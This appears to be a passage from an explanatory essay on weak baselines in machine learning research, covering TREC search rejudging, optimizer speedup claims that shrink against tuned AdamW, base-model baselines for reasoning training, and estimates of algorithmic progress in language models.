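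Voorhees and colleagues tested this on the 1999 TREC collection. They produced five new runs, three with neural models and two with BM25, and asked TREC assessors to judge the unjudged documents near the top of these runs. They did the same for most of the 1999 runs that had not contributed to the original judgments. Of the 3,842 newly judged documents, only 158 were relevant.

The team then ranked all 134 runs twice, with and without the new judgments. The two rankings were almost identical, with a Kendall's τ of 0.993 for MAP (1 means complete agreement, and −1 means one ranking is the reverse of the other). The original judgments were unusually thorough, so this may not hold for collections with fewer judgments. The result is still reassuring for Robust04, because its 249 topics include the 50 from this collection.

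The best of the three neural models, a version of BERT called monoBERT, scored 0.273, compared with 0.275 for BM25 with RM3 and 0.330 for the best automatic run from 1999. With the new judgments included, monoBERT and BM25 with RM3 both scored 0.272, so missing judgments can't explain why BERT was no better.

Voorhees and colleagues found this disappointing and hard to reconcile with the results on Robust04. But they had trained the neural models only on MS MARCO and had not tuned them for news articles. They had also applied monoBERT to the results of plain BM25, raising the score from 0.252 to 0.273. They did not apply it to the results of BM25 with RM3, so their experiment does not show whether the gains from RM3 and monoBERT would have added up.

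## The argument in machine learning and AI, 2017 to 2026

By the time Lin took back his criticism of neural search in late 2019, researchers had found similar problems in other areas of machine learning. In 2017 Gábor Melis and colleagues retested the LSTM, a neural network design from 1997 that reads a text one word at a time. Newer designs had beaten it on standard tests of language modelling, the task of predicting the next word. Once researchers tuned the LSTM properly, it outscored them, according to *running fast standing still*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The article also mentions a 2018 study of GANs, networks that learn to generate images, in which the original GAN did as well as later versions when researchers spent more computing power on tuning it.

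A 2020 news story in *Science* covered three more cases, which JPT's *Eye-Catching Advances in Some AI Fields Are Not Real* summarizes. One involved recommender systems, which suggest things like films. In 2019, Maurizio Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues reproduced seven neural recommenders and found that six failed to beat much simpler, older methods once those were tuned.

Davis Blalock of MIT and his colleagues studied pruning, which removes unneeded connections from a neural network so that it takes less computation to run. They looked at 81 pruning algorithms and saw no clear evidence of improvement over ten years. But researchers had rarely compared the algorithms properly, and Blalock said that even after fifty papers it wasn't obvious what the state of the art was. This finding is weaker than the one about recommenders, because it means only that nobody could tell whether pruning had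 improved.

Kevin Musgrave of Cornell compared a dozen loss functions, the formulas that measure a network's error during training. He tested them all on equal terms on an image retrieval task and found that accuracy had not improved since 2006. The newer systems in published papers were more accurate mainly because researchers had tested the newer loss functions on better networks and used more computing power for tuning. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) lists misidentifying the source of a gain among four bad habits in the field, and gives the example of crediting a new network design for a gain that came from tuning.

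### Weak baselines and other faults

In *Are We Learning Yet?* (2021), Liao, Taori and colleagues reviewed 107 papers that criticized how researchers test machine learning. They divided the problems into two kinds. Failures of internal validity, which include weak baselines, make a result wrong even on the test in question. With failures of external validity, the result is right but doesn't carry over to other problems.

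Programs that supposedly run the same method can produce very different results. On one simulated task, the best of three implementations of a reinforcement learning algorithm scored nearly 2,000, while another scored 500. A researcher could unknowingly pick the wrong one as a baseline. Test data can also be faulty. In CIFAR-100, a popular collection of images, 10% of the test images had duplicates in the training data, and removing them lowered models' scores by as much as 14%.

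Another possible failure is overfitting a reused test set. If thousands of researchers keep whichever version of their method scores best on the same questions, scores can rise through luck alone. But Liao and colleagues report that studies found little or no overfitting on several famous benchmarks, even after ten years of reuse. These included the image recognition test ImageNet and more than 100 Kaggle competitions. Most of these tests involved sorting things into categories, so other kinds of test may be more prone to overfitting.

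Overfitting makes scores too high, and researchers can check for it with fresh test questions. When the baseline is weak, the scores of both methods can be accurate while the gap between them is misleading. Fresh questions won't help much here, because the new method will probably beat the weak baseline on those too.

Weak baselines also differ from the random errors behind many false findings in psychology and medicine. *The Replication Crisis* (2013), an essay on those fields, warns that averaging many studies doesn't remove an error they all share. It cites a rule of thumb from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, which we can write as

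$$\text{error} \approx S \pm \frac{R}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $S$ is the shared error, $R$ is the typical random error and $N$ is the number of measurements. More measurements shrink only the second term. If ten papers use the same poorly tuned baseline, their average result will still be too favorable to new methods, however consistent the papers are with one another.

### How the search studies traveled

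In a 2018 essay, Lin helped spread the strongest reading of the 2009 survey by quoting its conclusion that there was "no evidence that ad-hoc retrieval technology has improved".

Writers on machine learning often used the 2019 survey of Robust04 results by Yang and colleagues as their example from search. Both JPT and the DeepLearning.AI article mention its finding that the best score dated from 2009. Liao and colleagues went further and wrote that a non-neural method from 2004 was better than all neural approaches developed through 2019. But the survey covered papers only up to 2018, and models like BERT soon beat the best 2004 run, so the field's best-known example of false progress was out of date by 2021.

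### A worked example: faster optimizers

A more recent case, involving the optimizers used to train language models, shows how much of a claimed gain can disappear. Researchers train a language model by having it predict text, measuring its error (the loss), and adjusting the numbers inside it, called parameters. The optimizer is the rule that determines each adjustment, and the standard one is AdamW. Since about 2023, researchers have proposed many replacements, most of which they claimed were about twice as fast.

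*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) lists ten claims that a new optimizer speeds up training. Eight are for a 2× speedup, one is for 1.4× and one is for 3×. These gains can't all be combined, because most of the optimizers replace the same part of the training setup. If they could be, training would be about 1,000 times faster.

A speedup of 2× here means roughly that the model reaches the same loss with half as much training text. We can split the claimed speedup into two factors:

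$$\frac{T_{old}}{T_{new}} = \frac{T_{old}}{T_{tuned}} \times \frac{T_{tuned}}{T_{new}}$$

$T_{old}$ is the amount of text AdamW needs with its usual settings, $T_{tuned}$ is the amount it needs with good settings, and $T_{new}$ is the amount the new optimizer needs. Only the ratio $T_{tuned}/T_{new}$ measures the new optimizer's advantage.

Suppose AdamW needs 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and the new optimizer needs 5 billion, for a claimed speedup of 2×. If AdamW also needs only 5 billion when properly tuned, the factor from tuning is 2 and the factor from the new optimizer is 1, so the new optimizer has no advantage.

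Wen and colleagues found something similar when they checked the baseline. At least six papers had taken their AdamW settings from a recipe for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. For a model with 100 million parameters, changing just the learning rate, which controls how large each adjustment is, made AdamW up to twice as fast.

Wen and colleagues then tuned AdamW and ten other optimizers with equal care. They changed one setting at a time, kept the best value, and went through the settings again until no change helped. They did this separately for six combinations of model size and amount of text. Giving every optimizer the same settings would have been unfair, because even similar optimizers can need very different ones. The weight decay setting, for example, works best at about 0.6 for Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW.

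They also waited until the end of training to compare the optimizers. Researchers usually lower the learning rate during training, and the leading optimizer can change as they do, so an earlier comparison can give the wrong result.

| Comparison | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Most published claims for new optimizers | 2× |
| AdamW with a better learning rate, over its old settings | up to 2× |
| New optimizers over tuned AdamW, small models | at most 1.4× |
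| Best new optimizers over tuned AdamW, 1.2 billion parameters | about 1.1× |

Some of the gain was real. The fastest optimizers, such as Muon and Soap, treat the parameters as matrices instead of adjusting each one separately. They consistently beat AdamW on small models, but their advantage shrank as the models grew. It may be even smaller in practice, because the comparison measures how much text training requires rather than how long it takes. Even when well implemented, these optimizers can take up to 10% longer per update, which would cancel nearly all of a 1.1× gain.

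The figure for the largest model is less certain than the others because Wen and colleagues tuned the optimizers directly only on models of up to about 500 million parameters, then estimated the best settings for 1.2 billion from the trend. Leading language models are far larger than any of these. Most developers of large models kept using AdamW, but the makers of Kimi K2, a large Chinese model, chose a version of Muon.

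Even careful researchers can disagree about which optimizer is best. Semenov and colleagues ran a similar comparison at about the same time and found that two other optimizers, Mars and AdEMAMix, beat Muon. Wen and colleagues think this is largely because of batch size, the amount of text a model processes between adjustments. Small batches give noisier information, and Mars and AdEMAMix are good at averaging out noise. Semenov's group did its most careful tuning with batches of 100,000 tokens or fewer, while Wen's used at least 400,000. The strength of a baseline can therefore depend on a laboratory's hardware.

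In 2021 Schmidt and colleagues tested an earlier generation of optimizers and concluded that unequal tuning could account for most of the claimed speedups. In 2025 Wen and colleagues wrote that fair tuning was still the exception.

### Reasoning models and their base models

The same question arises when developers train language models to reason. They start with a base model, which has only learned to predict text. Then they use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. The base model is the natural baseline, but researchers may underestimate its ability if they just give it a test question and score its answer.

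*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes an attempt to correct for this. On the usual tests, models with extra training for reasoning beat their base models by an average of 27.07%. Using reinforcement learning to adapt all the models, including the base models, to the test task removed most of the gap. One adapted base model beat several of the specially trained ones.

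DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on a stronger model's answers, kept its lead, so the adaptation doesn't seem to make all models equal. But the improved baseline has also had reinforcement learning, so it is no longer a plain base model. Training after the base stage may still be useful, but the experiment shows that much of the original gain came from familiarity with the task, which a model can also acquire in other ways.

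*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports a much easier way to strengthen the baseline. The researchers fixed the first two tokens of a base model's answer and let it write the rest. Without any examples or instructions to reason, the model could then perform nearly as well as it did after reinforcement learning. Choosing the two tokens is a form of tuning, so a fair comparison requires choosing them on questions outside the test set. Still, researchers who leave out this baseline may credit reinforcement learning with abilities that the base model already had.

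*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) examines what reinforcement learning changes by comparing a small base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with a version trained that way. The trained version wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 for the base model. The researchers then had the base model write most of each answer, but used the trained model's first-choice token wherever it differed from the base model's. These replacements occurred at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain from training.

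This combination needs the trained model at every step, so it isn't a baseline that could replace that model. But it suggests that reinforcement learning improved a few important choices, which can determine whether the model solves a problem, and left most of the model's writing unchanged.

### A method's gain and a field's progress

Weak baselines make it hard to tell which method deserves credit, but a field's best systems can improve anyway. The two questions need different measurements:

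$$\text{method's gain} = \text{new method} - \text{best alternative}$$

$$\text{field's progress} = \text{best score now} - \text{best score then}$$

A weak baseline distorts the first calculation but not the second, as long as both scores come from the same test. The 2009 survey was striking because it found both weak baselines and scores that barely rose, whereas the scores of language models have risen enormously.

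FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics from the research group Epoch AI, is a clear example. When Epoch launched its hardest set of problems, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's article *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Epoch had revised the problems between those dates, so the two scores aren't exactly comparable, but the revision is very unlikely to explain such a large difference.

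We can't tell from this progress whether any particular optimizer or training method works, because developers also used more computing power and better data, and they changed many parts of their systems at once. A company deciding where to spend its next research budget still needs to know which changes helped.

### Do the measured gains account for the total?

The puzzle for language models is almost the reverse of the one in search. Researchers estimate that training efficiency has improved hugely overall, but the individual gains they have measured look too small to explain the total.

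Epoch AI estimated that about every eight months, better algorithms halve the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. Over seven years, that would be an improvement of about 1,400×. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed that the current rate was about 4× a year, which would be about 16,000× over seven years.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026, tries to estimate the combined gain from individual algorithmic improvements. Its author admits to not being an expert and takes most of the figures from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a 2025 paper by Hans Gundlach and colleagues. The post credits mixture-of-experts, an important change that uses only part of the network for each token, with a gain of 2× or perhaps 3×. Five smaller changes together gave less than 1.5×, and the author allows another 2× for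 techniques that Gundlach's team left out. Multiplying these gives about 9×, which the author rounds to 10× for the period since 2018.

That total leaves out two larger changes. Around 2018 developers replaced LSTMs with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Tuning had kept LSTMs competitive with rival designs in 2017, but it wasn't enough to match the Transformer. In 2022 developers corrected a mistake about how to divide computing power between larger models and more training text.

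According to the post, Gundlach's explanation is that these two changes help large models more than small ones. Suppose the Transformer is 5 times as efficient as an LSTM at the size of 2018 models, and 50 times at the size of 2025 models. A company that switched to Transformers in 2018 and then only built larger ones would seem, by Epoch's method, to have gained another 10× from better algorithms, even though its algorithms had not changed since 2018.

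The optimizers' advantage, by contrast, shrank as models grew. So a comparison on small models can make a technique look either better or worse than it would on large ones. For language models, we need to know whether a gain holds at other scales as well as when other techniques are added.

The author suspects that Amodei's figure includes some double counting. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity, then buys more chips, and the larger system uses only 40%. Its engineers then get back to 60%. They have made the system 1.5 times as efficient, but anyone who has already counted the new chips at 60% should not count this gain again. The author is guessing at what Amodei meant, though, and is still confused by the figure.

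Better training data may explain much of the rest. As a check, the post uses nanochat, a small language model by Andrej Karpathy. Nanochat matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs about $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. The author suggests that this 600-fold saving might be the product of 6× from cheaper hardware, 8× from better data, 5× from better learning algorithms and 2.5× from engineering for particular hardware.

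These factors multiply to 600, but the author chose them to show that such an explanation was possible. Only the hardware figure comes from a separate estimate. The author had recently raised the estimate for learning algorithms from 3–5× to 10×, after comments on an earlier version, and had no figure for techniques that let models handle long texts.

To settle the question, researchers would have to add and remove each change at several model sizes, much as Armstrong and colleagues did with the parts of the Indri search engine. This would be very expensive for large models. The post suggests that cost was one reason developers took until 2022 to correct their mistake about model size and training text, since finding the mistake required many huge training runs. Until then, even the leading laboratories trained their largest models with poorly chosen settings.
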